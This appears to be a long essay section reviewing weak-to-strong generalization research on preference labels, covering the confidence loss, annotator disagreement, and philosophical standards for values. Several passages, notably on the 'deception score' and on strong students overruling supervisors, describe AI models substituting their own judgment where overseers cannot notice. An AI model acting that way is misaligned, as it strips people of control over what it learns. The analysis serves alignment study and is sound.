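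### What an "outcome-gradable" task grades

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong training for their agents because it is "outcome-gradable." A program can compute PGR on a held-out test without anyone judging whether the research was good. In its announcement, Anthropic says the problem has "a single, objective measure of success" and contrasts it with "fuzzier" alignment problems that are harder to check.

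*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms more fully. A task is *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answers, as with a mathematical proof. It is *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Computing PGR is crisp, since anyone with the same predictions and labels will get the same number. Deciding which of two chat replies is better is often fuzzy. Annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs in HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets the agents' models learned from.

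Whether the experiment as a whole is crisp therefore depends on its goal. If the goal is to predict which reply HelpSteer's annotators preferred, the score measures success directly, because the labels record those preferences. But if the goal is a model that can judge replies, the labels are only evidence of which reply is better, and using them requires an argument that they are good evidence.

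Bowkis and colleagues think that tasks of the second sort are common throughout alignment research. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see how it behaves, so researchers measure something else and then judge how much they can infer from it about the behavior they care about. Bowkis and colleagues count the automated weak-to-strong study among the early uses of AI agents for "optimising against alignment metrics," and they say people still have to decide whether such agents have improved the property of interest or only the metric. The half-point gain on production data is a reason to take that question seriously, though it came from a single trial of one method.

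*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study in which AI agents worked on ten known faults in models, states its scope more cautiously. It limits its findings to problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and calls those evaluations "only proxies" for misbehavior in real use.

Anthropic hopes that good weak-to-strong methods developed on crisp tasks could later train models to evaluate fuzzy ones. This would require the kind of carry-over that Le and colleagues found to be unreliable between preference datasets. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a task is hard to judge, researchers can't check directly whether the training has carried over to it.

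### Changing only the annotators

To find out how much of the loss comes from the labelers, an experiment would have to keep the prompts and replies the same and change who labels them. Researchers would recruit labelers from two populations, P and Q, give them the same instructions, and have both groups label every pair. They would train a weak supervisor, a student and a ceiling model on P's labels, then score all three on the same held-out pairs, once against P's labels and once against Q's. They would then repeat the procedure with Q's labels as gold.

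The experiment would also need a second panel from P, because any two groups of annotators will differ somewhat by chance, even if they come from the same population. Suppose P's student matches 75% of the first panel's labels, 74% of the second panel's and 68% of Q's. One point of the seven-point drop between the first panel and Q reflects the choice of individuals, and the other six reflect the difference between populations. If the student instead matched 74% of Q's labels, the preferences it recovered from P would carry over to Q almost completely, at least on these questions. A third comparison, with new instructions for P, would show the effect of the annotation policy.

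No published weak-to-strong study appears to have tested whether recovered preferences carry over to other labels, but several other studies have carried out parts of such a test. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups in the United States rate the same 25,500 online comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither, and five members of each group rated every comment. Overall the groups gave similar ratings, with differences in both directions. But for about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ group differed from the third group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. For example, one commenter wrote sarcastically that Jesus had told people to love their neighbors unless the neighbor was gay. Four of the five raters in the third group called this toxic, but none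 of the five LGBTQ raters did.

Goyal and colleagues then trained one classifier on each group's ratings. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels performed best of the three on HateCheck, a test set for hate speech detection, and worst on a test set of news comments labeled by ordinary crowdworkers. But they did not test each classifier on the other groups' ratings, which would have shown directly how well one group's judgments predict another's.

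Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to chatbot training in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies from a shared pool of 1,761 prompts and replies, mostly about gender. They then trained seven language models separately on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The resulting models differed by three to five percentage points. For instance, women rated the replies as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text.

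This is good evidence that the choice of annotators changes what a model learns, even when the material is the same. It doesn't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings, because GPT-4o-mini scored the results by the same standard for every group. Each person also rated only five items, and each item had about three raters, so the groups rated overlapping but not identical sets of items. Agreement within each group was also low, which makes a second panel from the same population even more necessary.

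*AIR* (2025) compares six sets of annotation instructions, from a bare request to score one reply up to a request to compare two replies using detailed guidelines and explain the decision. But the annotator is an AI model, so the comparison can't show how people would respond to the same changes.

Researchers could run at least a small version of the full experiment with existing data. Goyal and colleagues have released every individual rating, and because each group has five raters, researchers could divide the ratings to imitate a second panel. But the experiment would cover only toxicity in news comments. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a collection with 25 ratings per reply, which is enough to measure disagreement precisely, but its 750 replies are probably too few to train on.

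Community Alignment is more promising for chat preferences. At least ten people judged each of its 2,582 sets of four replies. Each choice gives three pairs, because the chosen reply beat the other three, so one choice per set would give about 7,700 pairs. Divided between supervisor and student, that is roughly as many as Le and colleagues had for RAIL. Whether that would be enough to compare countries depends on how many of each set's judges came from each country, and a test set would have to come from the same pairs.

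## When a strong model overrules its supervisor on a question of value

A student that only reproduces its supervisor's labels has a PGR of zero. To do better, it has to disagree with some of those labels and match the gold labels more often than not when it does. In a chess puzzle, a successful disagreement means the student found a better move. But if the supervisor labels a comment offensive and the student labels it inoffensive, the student may have detected something the supervisor missed, or it may be applying a different standard learned from its pretraining text.

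### How the confidence loss works

The technique that raised PGR most on the original language tasks makes it easier for a student to contradict its supervisor. Burns and colleagues call it an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and the usual one grows as the student's prediction moves away from the supervisor's label. The confidence loss adds a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the student's own best guess:

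$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

*f*(*x*) is the student's probability of "yes" on question *x*, and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) is the supervisor's. The term with the hat is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one probability fits another, and α is the weight on the student's own rounded prediction. Together, the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty whose target is (1 − α) times the supervisor's probability plus α times the student's rounded prediction.

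Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, which is above the threshold. Ordinary training pulls the student down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so training moves the student slightly further from its supervisor. Even if the supervisor were certain of "no," the target would be 75%. When α is at least 0.5, no supervisor label can move the target to the other side of 50%.

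The supervisor still has some influence. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student begins by learning from the supervisor's labels alone. The threshold also moves so that half the questions in each batch count as "yes," which suits the balanced datasets in the study. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggest taking that share from the supervisor's predictions. On a task about offensive comments, the supervisor would determine how many comments count as offensive, and the student would strongly influence which ones.

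After ordinary training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. With the confidence loss, they agreed less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, students matched the gold labels better than they matched the weak labels they had trained on. But this analysis counts any label that differs from gold as a "mistake", whatever the reason.

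### Correcting a judgment or replacing it

In one of the easier chess puzzles, White has just moved a rook to a square where Black's queen can take it. If White takes the queen in return, Black's remaining rook gives checkmate. Suppose a supervisor labels taking the rook as not the best move, and the student overrules that label. Anyone can play out the moves and see that the student is right, regardless of why it favored the capture.

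A comparable case about values could arise with a sarcastic comment about Jesus and gay neighbors from Goyal and colleagues' study. Most raters from outside the study's two minority groups called the comment toxic. A supervisor trained on such ratings might label it toxic too, and a strong student might confidently overrule that label.

Perhaps the raters took the comment literally and thought its writer was attacking gay people. If they changed their minds once someone explained the sarcasm, the student has made a **correction**, meaning that it reached the judgment the raters would have given if they had understood the comment.

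But perhaps the raters understood the sarcasm and objected to a joke that mocked religion. The student may have answered as it did because it has read a great deal of internet text in which such jokes are ordinary. In this case, explaining the comment to the raters wouldn't change their minds, and the student has made a **substitution**, replacing their standard with another one. The student outputs "not toxic" either way, so its answer alone isn't enough to tell which of the two has happened.

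Burns and colleagues rely on something like this distinction when they describe how weak-to-strong training might help align superhuman systems. They explicitly assume that the strong model has a concept such as honesty that extends to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. Their experiments can't test that assumption because they compare the strong model's answers only with existing labels.

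The experiments also differ from the intended use in who gets overruled. In the experiments, the supervisor is a small model that imitates human judgments imperfectly, so a student that contradicts it may be moving closer to those judgments. When people supervise a superhuman system, a student that contradicts its labels is contradicting the people themselves, and there is no second set of human labels to compare its answers with.

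### Equal accuracy, unequal results

How well a student overcomes its supervisor's errors depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for the same questions, all with the same error rate as a weak model's labels. The wrong labels fell on random questions in one set, and in others on the longest questions, the shortest, or those where the strong ceiling was least confident. PGR varied greatly between these sets.

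When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training because there was no rule to learn. When the errors came from a weak model, students often began to reproduce them partway through training, as on the reward-modeling task. They learned the errors on the longest questions much faster, because "give the opposite answer if the question is long" is an easy rule to learn.

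A simpler experiment with science questions separates the two effects. The supervisor was a classifier that used some of a model's internal features, and the student used all of them, so it could in principle reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the labels instead contained the same number of random errors, the student became far more accurate than its labels. Burns and colleagues then added random errors to a supervisor's predictable ones. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added.

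In the most extreme test, every prompt included the supervisor's answer, ending with text such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Copying the supervisor now took no skill, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though students still improved noticeably on a few tasks.

The student is trained only on questions and labels, so it can reproduce a departure from the gold labels if the departure follows a pattern, whether or not the labels are wrong. Opinions follow patterns too. A population might find all swearing offensive, even in "Damn, that's a good recipe," and the student could learn that rule about as easily as the one about long questions.

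If the gold labels come from this population, a student that learns the rule scores higher than one that overrules it. If they come from people who don't mind friendly swearing, the scores are reversed, and the student that learned the rule is counted as having copied its supervisor's mistakes. The two students and their training data could be exactly the same in both cases, so the choice of gold labels alone determines whether the rule counts as an opinion the student should learn or an error it should correct.

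The result with random errors suggests that a student may also discard minority opinions. Suppose one annotator in ten objects to friendly swearing, each comment has one annotator, and the dataset doesn't record who labeled what. About a tenth of the comments with friendly swearing will then be labeled "offensive," with no visible pattern. A student would tend to treat these labels like random errors and predict "not offensive" for such comments, so the minority's view would disappear from its predictions without anyone having judged that view mistaken.

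Today's students may also overrule their supervisors more readily than future ones will. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduce fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students do, on the ChatGPT comparisons as well as the other tasks. Pretraining prepared these students to predict human writing, not a small model's quirks. A future system trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so copying human supervisors, including their errors, may be easy for it. This would be a failure on a coding task, but predicting what people would say may be most of the task when the question is what a population finds offensive.

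### Who makes the final choice

The confidence loss treats a student's confidence as a sign that it is right, which can be a mistake even on factual questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used the small model GPT-2 to supervise a student with 14 billion parameters. The confidence loss raised the student's accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a set of reading comprehension questions, it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%.

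Lang and colleagues propose overruling the supervisor only when the strong model is probably right. They train a classifier to estimate how likely the strong model is to be right, using its answers on other datasets and the gold labels for those questions. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on the strong model's own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. This method scored 83.3% on the science questions and 68.6% on BoolQ, better than the confidence loss on both.

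Lang and colleagues tested the method only on question answering. To use it on offensive comments, someone would have to choose gold labels to train the classifier, and "knowing the answer" would then mean agreeing with the raters who supplied those labels. If the raters objected to friendly swearing, the classifier would give a low estimate to a strong model that accepted it, and the student would train on the supervisor's labels. If the raters were more tolerant, the same strong model would be allowed to overrule the supervisor.

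Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) think it is dangerous to let the strong model overrule its supervisor at all (*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). In their example, a user asks a chatbot for its opinion on current immigration policies. In one reply, the chatbot explains that an AI has no personal opinions and offers relevant information. In the other, it calls the policies unfair to people seeking better opportunities. Under the labeling norm, a chatbot should stay neutral on sensitive topics, so the neutral reply is correct.

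A strong model that hasn't learned this norm might confidently prefer the opinionated reply because it answers the question. If the weak model had chosen the neutral reply, a method that relies on the strong model's confidence would replace a correct label with an incorrect one. Li and colleagues call this a "risky correction" and fear that a superhuman AI could do the same to human annotations. They also don't think the weak model should be used alone. A model trained mostly on text from outside America might have learned the norm but not that immigration is a sensitive topic there.

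Their method, SEAM, which Le and colleagues also tested, therefore divides the work between the two models. It starts from 11 principles, such as being informative, protecting privacy and staying objective. For each pair of replies, the strong model selects a relevant principle and uses it to write reasons for preferring each reply. A program measures how much these reasons reduce the strong model's uncertainty about which reply is better. The program keeps adding principles as long as the uncertainty falls, then passes the reasons to the weak model, which chooses the label.

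This leaves the final choice to the weak model, but the strong model still influences it by picking the principles and writing the reasons, and the strong model's confidence determines which reasons the weak model sees. If the strong model leans toward opinionated replies, that could affect the label even if it never chooses the label itself. The norm in the example is also a choice. Li and colleagues compiled their principles from earlier research and from OpenAI's published rules for its models. Someone who thinks a direct question deserves a direct answer might call the same overruling an improvement.

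The results show that SEAM produces better labels, but they give little support to the fear of risky corrections. On the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, the weak model's labels matched the human annotators' only 42.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Li and colleagues adapted the confidence method to replace the weak label with the strong model's choice on the half of the pairs where the strong model was most confident. This raised agreement with the annotators to 44.1%.

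Overruling the weak model slightly improved the labels on all six datasets in the study. It may still have replaced many correct labels while fixing more incorrect ones. SEAM reached 51.0% on the harmlessness data, or 57.8% after discarding the half of the pairs with the least informative reasons. A student trained on those labels scored 50.2% on the test, so it predicted which reply the annotators considered less harmful no better than chance.

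### Asking another model who was right

The usual defense of overruling annotators is that they make mistakes. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, looked for such mistakes in HH-RLHF. They trained a small model (125 million parameters) on half of the data and had it label the other half. It matched the annotators' choices on 60.6% of pairs, not far below the roughly 63% agreement between the annotators and Anthropic's researchers. A separate reward model scored replies from larger chatbots trained on the small model's labels about as highly as replies from those trained on the annotators' labels.

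Tao and Li then examined the pairs on which the small model and the workers disagreed. The same reward model scored the small model's choice higher in 44.3% of them, and GPT-4 preferred that choice in 46% of the pairs it compared. They conclude that the small model's feedback was better than the workers' in nearly half of the disputed cases. The small model is a weak labeler rather than a strong student, but the difficulty of deciding whether it or the workers were right is the same.

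The figures also mean that the reward model sided with the workers more often than with the small model. One would expect a nearly even split if most of the disputed pairs were close calls. Tao and Li had GPT-4 judge 100 disputed pairs ten times each. On average, 66% of its verdicts on a pair favored the same reply. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side would come up about 62% of the time on average, so GPT-4 was barely more consistent than chance. On pairs where the small model and the workers agreed, GPT-4's figure was 84%.

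Training results support the same conclusion. Tao and Li trained a student only on pairs where the small model disagreed with the workers, using the small model's choices as labels. The student still improved considerably, as scored by the reward model. When they instead trained on a random set of the same size with the workers' labels reversed, the student ended up worse than before training. The small model had evidently disagreed with the workers mostly on pairs where the choice made little difference.

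Some examples also leave doubt about the judge. When a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the worker chose a reply asking whether the user meant nutrients in particular, while the small model chose a list that included kale and broccoli. The reward model scored the list 6.82 and the clarifying question 3.25. The worker may have been careless, or may have liked a chatbot that checks what the user wants to know.

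In another example, a user asks why weight affects tolerance to alcohol. The small model's choice suggests that heavier people may have a lower tolerance, which is roughly the reverse of the usual pattern. The worker's choice incorrectly claims that the body stores alcohol as fat. The reward model scored the small model's choice higher, 8.05 to 6.66, perhaps because it sounds more careful, so a higher score doesn't establish that the worker made a mistake.

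A reward model can also disagree with human labels it was trained on directly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model from OpenAssistant before and after training on HH-RLHF. After training, the model still gave a higher score to the reply the worker had rejected in 26% of the 160,800 pairs. In 8% of all pairs, it had agreed with the worker before training and disagreed afterwards.

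Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo assess the helpfulness and harmlessness of each reply. It found no difference on 73% of the pairs. Among the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the worker 86% of the time when the reward model had matched the worker both before and after training, but only 34% of the time when the reward model had contradicted the worker both times.

Two models developed separately thus tended to disagree with the same human labels. The workers may have made mistakes that both models avoided. Or both models may have learned a similar idea of helpfulness and harm from similar text, one that the workers didn't share. Revel and colleagues suspect some shared understanding of these concepts but can't investigate its origin without the pretraining data. They also found that the replies in many pairs were hard to tell apart. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have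 to show the disputed pairs to people and ask for their reasons, because a third model could have the same leanings as the first two.

### When harmlessness competes with helpfulness

A student may also disagree with its supervisor because its training includes a second goal. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to recognize the less harmful of two replies, using labels from weak ones. One student trained only on those labels. Another also trained on 4,000 comparisons labeled for helpfulness. For a third, training added a push toward the harmful reply whenever the student already leaned that way.

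Adding a second goal made students wrong about some pairs that the harmlessness-only student got right. Yang and colleagues call this loss the conflict tax. They wanted to know whether it fell on pairs the weak model understood, where a supervisor could notice the change, or on pairs that only the strong model understood. They measure this with a deception score:

$$\text{Deception score} = \frac{\text{lost pairs that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't}}{\text{all lost pairs}}$$

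A pair is "known" to a model if the model gives the gold answer a probability above 75%. If the second goal made the student lose 200 correct answers, 60 of them on pairs known only to the strong model, the score would be 30%. Yang and colleagues found some losses of this kind in every setting, and the score rose as the difference in ability between the two models grew. Using a medium-sized model as an intermediate supervisor reduced the score somewhat.

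The deception score measures only where the lost answers are, not whether the student intended to mislead. Its rise with the ability gap could also be partly arithmetic, because a stronger student can correctly judge more pairs that its supervisor can't. More of the losses would then fall among those pairs even if they were spread at random.

Whether an answer counts as lost also depends on the gold labels, which here cover only harmlessness. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One reply lists the combinations to avoid, and the other declines to answer. Harmlessness labels might favor the refusal, while a student trained to be both helpful and harmless might favor the list. This would count as a lost answer, although many people who want both qualities in a chatbot would prefer the list. The student has resolved a conflict between two of its trainers' goals,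 and the harmlessness labels can't show whether it did so as the trainers would have wanted.

Where these changes occur still matters for oversight. If a student changes its priorities mostly on cases its supervisor doesn't understand, people are unlikely to notice, let alone find out whether the student corrected the supervisor's priorities or substituted its own.

### Whether the student should have the last word

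Burns and colleagues list the ability to disagree with wrong labels as one property of a good method, and the same reasoning applies to values. Annotators hurry, misread sarcasm and sometimes apply their own principles inconsistently. A student model that copied these errors would serve them worse than one that worked out what they were trying to express. If a model were never allowed to overrule its annotators, a superhuman one could judge harm no better than they do, even when the harm lay in technical details they couldn't follow.

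Li and colleagues object that if the strong model's judgment overrides its supervisor's, people no longer control what the model learns. This would be a problem even if the model's judgments were better by some reasonable standard, because the people who have to live with the system never agreed to that standard. Replacing supervisors' judgments with those of strong models could also push many communities in the same direction. If the models rely on similar pretraining, they may well share the secular and individualist leaning that Zhang and colleagues found in nearly all language models' answers.

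Both sides can accept that a student should overrule an annotator who misread the dose of a medicine, since the annotator would probably welcome the correction. They disagree about whether it should do so when the annotator has understood everything and still rejects the student's judgment. The studies of HH-RLHF give little reason to side with the student in those cases, because many of the disputed pairs are close calls, where overruling gains little, and the evidence that the annotators were wrong comes from other models.

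Preference labels and the confidence loss don't separate facts from values, which makes it hard to let students overrule people only about facts. If a student is as confident that smacking a dog is cruel as it is that a dose is wrong, the loss strengthens both answers in the same way.

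## From recovered labels to value alignment: the argument premise by premise

Suppose a strong student trained on harmlessness labels reaches a PGR of 90%. Burns and colleagues don't claim that such a student would be aligned with human values, but it is a natural way to read a high score on labels for "harmless." To get from the score to that conclusion, someone has to accept five more claims:

1. The labels record what the annotators judged.
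2. Those judgments express the annotators' values, not surface features or haste.
3. The values of this annotator population are a proper standard for the system.
4. A model that predicts the judgments will also act on them.
5. What the model has learned extends to cases the annotators could not assess.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

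The score is also a weaker starting point than it sounds, because even a student that matched the best ceiling on the ChatGPT comparisons would differ from the labelers' choices on about 28% of pairs.

### What the labels record

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the first claim is false for that dataset. In datasets with human labels, random errors in the test labels, such as misclicks, cancel out of PGR, so they don't weaken the argument much.

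A less obvious objection is that the annotator may have had no judgment to record. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of the idea that AI systems should satisfy human preferences, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people sometimes can't rank two options because they are good in such different ways. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at risk of severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An annotator might likewise be unable to rank a blunt, accurate reply against a kind, vague one.

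Being unable to compare two replies is different from judging them tied. If the replies were exactly equal, correcting a spelling mistake in one would make it better overall. But an annotator who can't compare bluntness with kindness still can't after the correction. The form requires a choice anyway, and the dataset then contains a label that looks like any other.

If annotators choose at random in such cases, their labels behave like accidental errors, but if they fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer reply, their labels reflect that habit. The claim therefore holds for most human labels, though an unknown share of labels on hard pairs are exceptions.

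### Why an annotator preferred one reply

A label shows which reply an annotator chose but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences as the end product of a process in which people evaluate each option under separate concepts, such as honesty or tact, then weigh those evaluations against each other if they can, and finally choose. Two annotators can choose the same reply, one for its honesty and the other for its brevity, but they would disagree about an honest reply that was long.

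A student can therefore score well by learning the wrong rule. Suppose annotators always choose the more honest reply, which is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. A student that has learned only to pick the longer reply, and nothing about honesty, will match 90% of the labels. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 100%, this student's PGR is 67%.

The best reply to this objection is that a large, varied dataset contains pairs in which the longer answer is the less honest one, and a strong model may use them to work out whether length or honesty matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models learn roughly what many evaluative words mean from human text, so the model may also start with some grasp of honesty. In the example, however, only one pair in ten distinguishes honesty from length. To rule out that the model relies on length, an experimenter would have to report accuracy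 on those pairs separately.

Even an annotator who chooses for good reasons may not be expressing personal values. HH-RLHF workers answered a question about which reply was more harmful, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. Someone who doesn't mind swearing at home can still mark it as wrong in a customer service chatbot. The label shows how that person understands the standard for such chatbots, but we can't infer from it how they think people should talk.

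This reading makes the second claim easier to defend, because the labels no longer have to reflect anyone's deepest commitments. It also narrows the conclusion, because a student that recovers the labels has learned only how these annotators apply a standard for chatbots. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models built on such judgments to be poor guides outside the context in which people made them.

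### Whose values should set the standard

Even if labels expressed the annotators' values perfectly, that wouldn't mean an AI system should serve those values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, bases this point on the distinction between facts and values. Facts about what people choose or believe don't determine what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. People choose things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. People who have had hard lives may learn to want less than they deserve. Gabriel concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices."

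Philosophers disagree about what should replace existing choices. To compare their answers on a single case, suppose users ask a chatbot about smacking a dog, and 60 of 100 annotators see nothing wrong with it.

**Majority rule** makes the 60's choice the gold label. Gabriel sets out several arguments for voting. Groups may decide better than individuals, and under majority rule more people live under rules they have endorsed. Giving each person one vote treats people as equals. Voting can also make a rule legitimate, because people have actively approved it.

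These are arguments for letting people vote on the principles that govern AI, ideally after public discussion. The annotators were paid to compare replies, but nobody elected them, and most of the chatbot's future users had no say. Only the claim that groups decide better could support majority labels without a vote, and it fails when most of the group has the same blind spot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, for example, a system trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm.

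They suggest it may be better to favor the people most directly affected by a harm, or even to give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. These rules can conflict. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, none of the LGBTQ raters called the sarcastic comment about Jesus and gay neighbors toxic, so favoring them would make the gold label "not toxic," while giving all the weight to the strongest objection would make it "toxic." A Christian rater who took offense could also claim to be affected, so someone has to decide who counts as affected before applying the first rule.

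Ordinary preference training doesn't follow majority rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training on pooled labels amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that gives a reply one point each time a voter ranks another reply below it. Suppose three annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Reply A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two. The reward model would put B first, although three of the five annotators prefer A to both alternatives. If the test compares A with B and uses a randomly chosen annotator's choice as the gold label, the model will be wrong three times out of five.

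**Pluralist accounts** assume that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about morality. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. He proposes looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. People might already agree on some principles for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Or they might ask which principles they would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance," without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society.

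People who disagree about smacking a dog might still agree on how a chatbot should answer an owner who asks about it. The chatbot could explain what the law allows, describe the risks and suggest gentler methods. Some people would support this for the dog's sake, and others because it leaves the decision to the owner. The gold label would then go to the reply that follows the agreed principle, whichever view of smacking has 60 supporters.

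Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also let the standard vary with a system's role. A tool for novelists may need to describe a character hitting a dog, while a veterinary advice service shouldn't recommend hitting one. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standard. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favors principles that come from fair public deliberation and that may vary somewhat with local customs.

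People often agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents that converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed substantially in how they interpreted them. This is a difficulty for an experiment, which needs a verdict on every pair of replies, because agreeing that replies should be harmless doesn't settle which of two polite refusals is better.

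Agreement can also be wrong or go out of date. Gabriel points to injustices that people once accepted, and advises against tying AI too closely to present morality. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that labels capture annotators' preferences at the time of collection and don't update as people and the world change.

**Idealized accounts** ask what people would judge under better conditions. In ideal observer theory, an act is right if a suitably informed and impartial observer would approve of it. The philosopher Jason Kawall stresses that the observer's approval makes the act right, rather than just detecting that it is. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, the best-known version, by Roderick Firth, requires an observer who knows every nonmoral fact, and Firth accepted that any plausible description of this observer would be "a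 partial description of God." Ben-Moshe objects that people have no clear way to find out how such a being would react and no obvious reason to care.

Ben-Moshe prefers a more modest observer, based on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator." People notice that those who judge them are often misinformed or have something to gain, so they imagine a judge who is well informed and has nothing to gain. At first this imagined judge may apply only their own society's standards, and in a slaveholding society it might leave enslaved people out. It becomes universal when it considers the perspective of everyone the act affects. Using this standard would correct for the annotators' ignorance and self-interest. But Ben-Moshe's account is about people's perspectives, so it doesn't settle how much the dog's suffering counts.

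In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want, which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. This can differ from a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. On this account, if most of the 60 annotators would change their minds after learning more about how smacking affects dogs, the label should be reversed.

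Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a corrected wish to the person as they are now. Fred's distance is short, since he would agree as soon as he saw inside the box. Yudkowsky thinks people guess badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good, so they shouldn't correct a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. Gabriel adds that better information may not be enough, since a well-informed person who reasons clearly can still want to hurt someone.

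These accounts can all treat one worker's choice as evidence, whether of what most people think, which principles they could share or what they would conclude on reflection, but none makes it the standard. The third claim is therefore too strong as stated. It is easiest to defend where the accounts give the same answer, such as on refusing to help someone poison a neighbor's dog, but nearly any sensible population would label such pairs the same way.

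### Predicting verdicts and acting on them

Suppose an anthropologist has spent twenty years in a village with strict rules about food, marriage and hospitality, and can predict without error what the villagers will decide in any case. She shares none of their views. She thinks the food rules are pointless and the marriage rules unjust, and she ignores both when she is away. If the villagers' verdicts were gold labels, she would score 100%, the same as a devout villager who knew the rules equally well. Her knowledge would be as useful for cheating the villagers without getting caught as for being a considerate guest.

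A high PGR is evidence that the model knows what the anthropologist and the devout villager both know, but it doesn't show whether the model also holds the villager's values.

One might reply that a reward model doesn't need to care about the rules, because it never acts and developers only use its scores to train a chatbot. Similarly, if the village hired the anthropologist to grade an apprentice, the apprentice would learn to behave as the villagers want as long as she graded accurately, whatever she thought of their customs.

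This is a good answer for reward models, but it shifts the difficulty to the policy trained against them. That training reinforces any output that scores highly, even when the score is one of the reward model's rare mistakes. One assumption behind Burns and colleagues' plan for aligning superhuman systems is that either a small amount of training against the learned concept will be enough, or researchers will find ways to keep the concept reliable under heavier training. Their preference experiments stop at the reward model, so they test neither possibility.

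A model might also behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, provide some evidence about this. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. For 49 of them, they were able to assemble 4,000 pairs of replies from public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which one reply clearly followed the value better. They then trained separate copies of four open models on each value and tested them in 11,188 written scenarios where two values recommended different actions.

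Training on a value made the models choose the actions it recommended more consistently. This supports the fourth claim, at least for choices in written scenarios, as scored by another language model. But training on one value also changed how the models acted on others, in ways that the values' descriptions barely predicted. The similarity between two descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how far training on one value carried over to the other, while the best methods based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45. A student trained on harmlessness labels might therefore become more or less honest as a side effect, and measuring PGR on harmlessness would not detect the change.

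The values a chatbot expresses can also change with the wording of a question. For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) drew about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's coverage of controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary part of development. A model scores 100 if it takes the same position both times and 0 if it contradicts itself completely. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 68, GPT-4o about 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 about 19.

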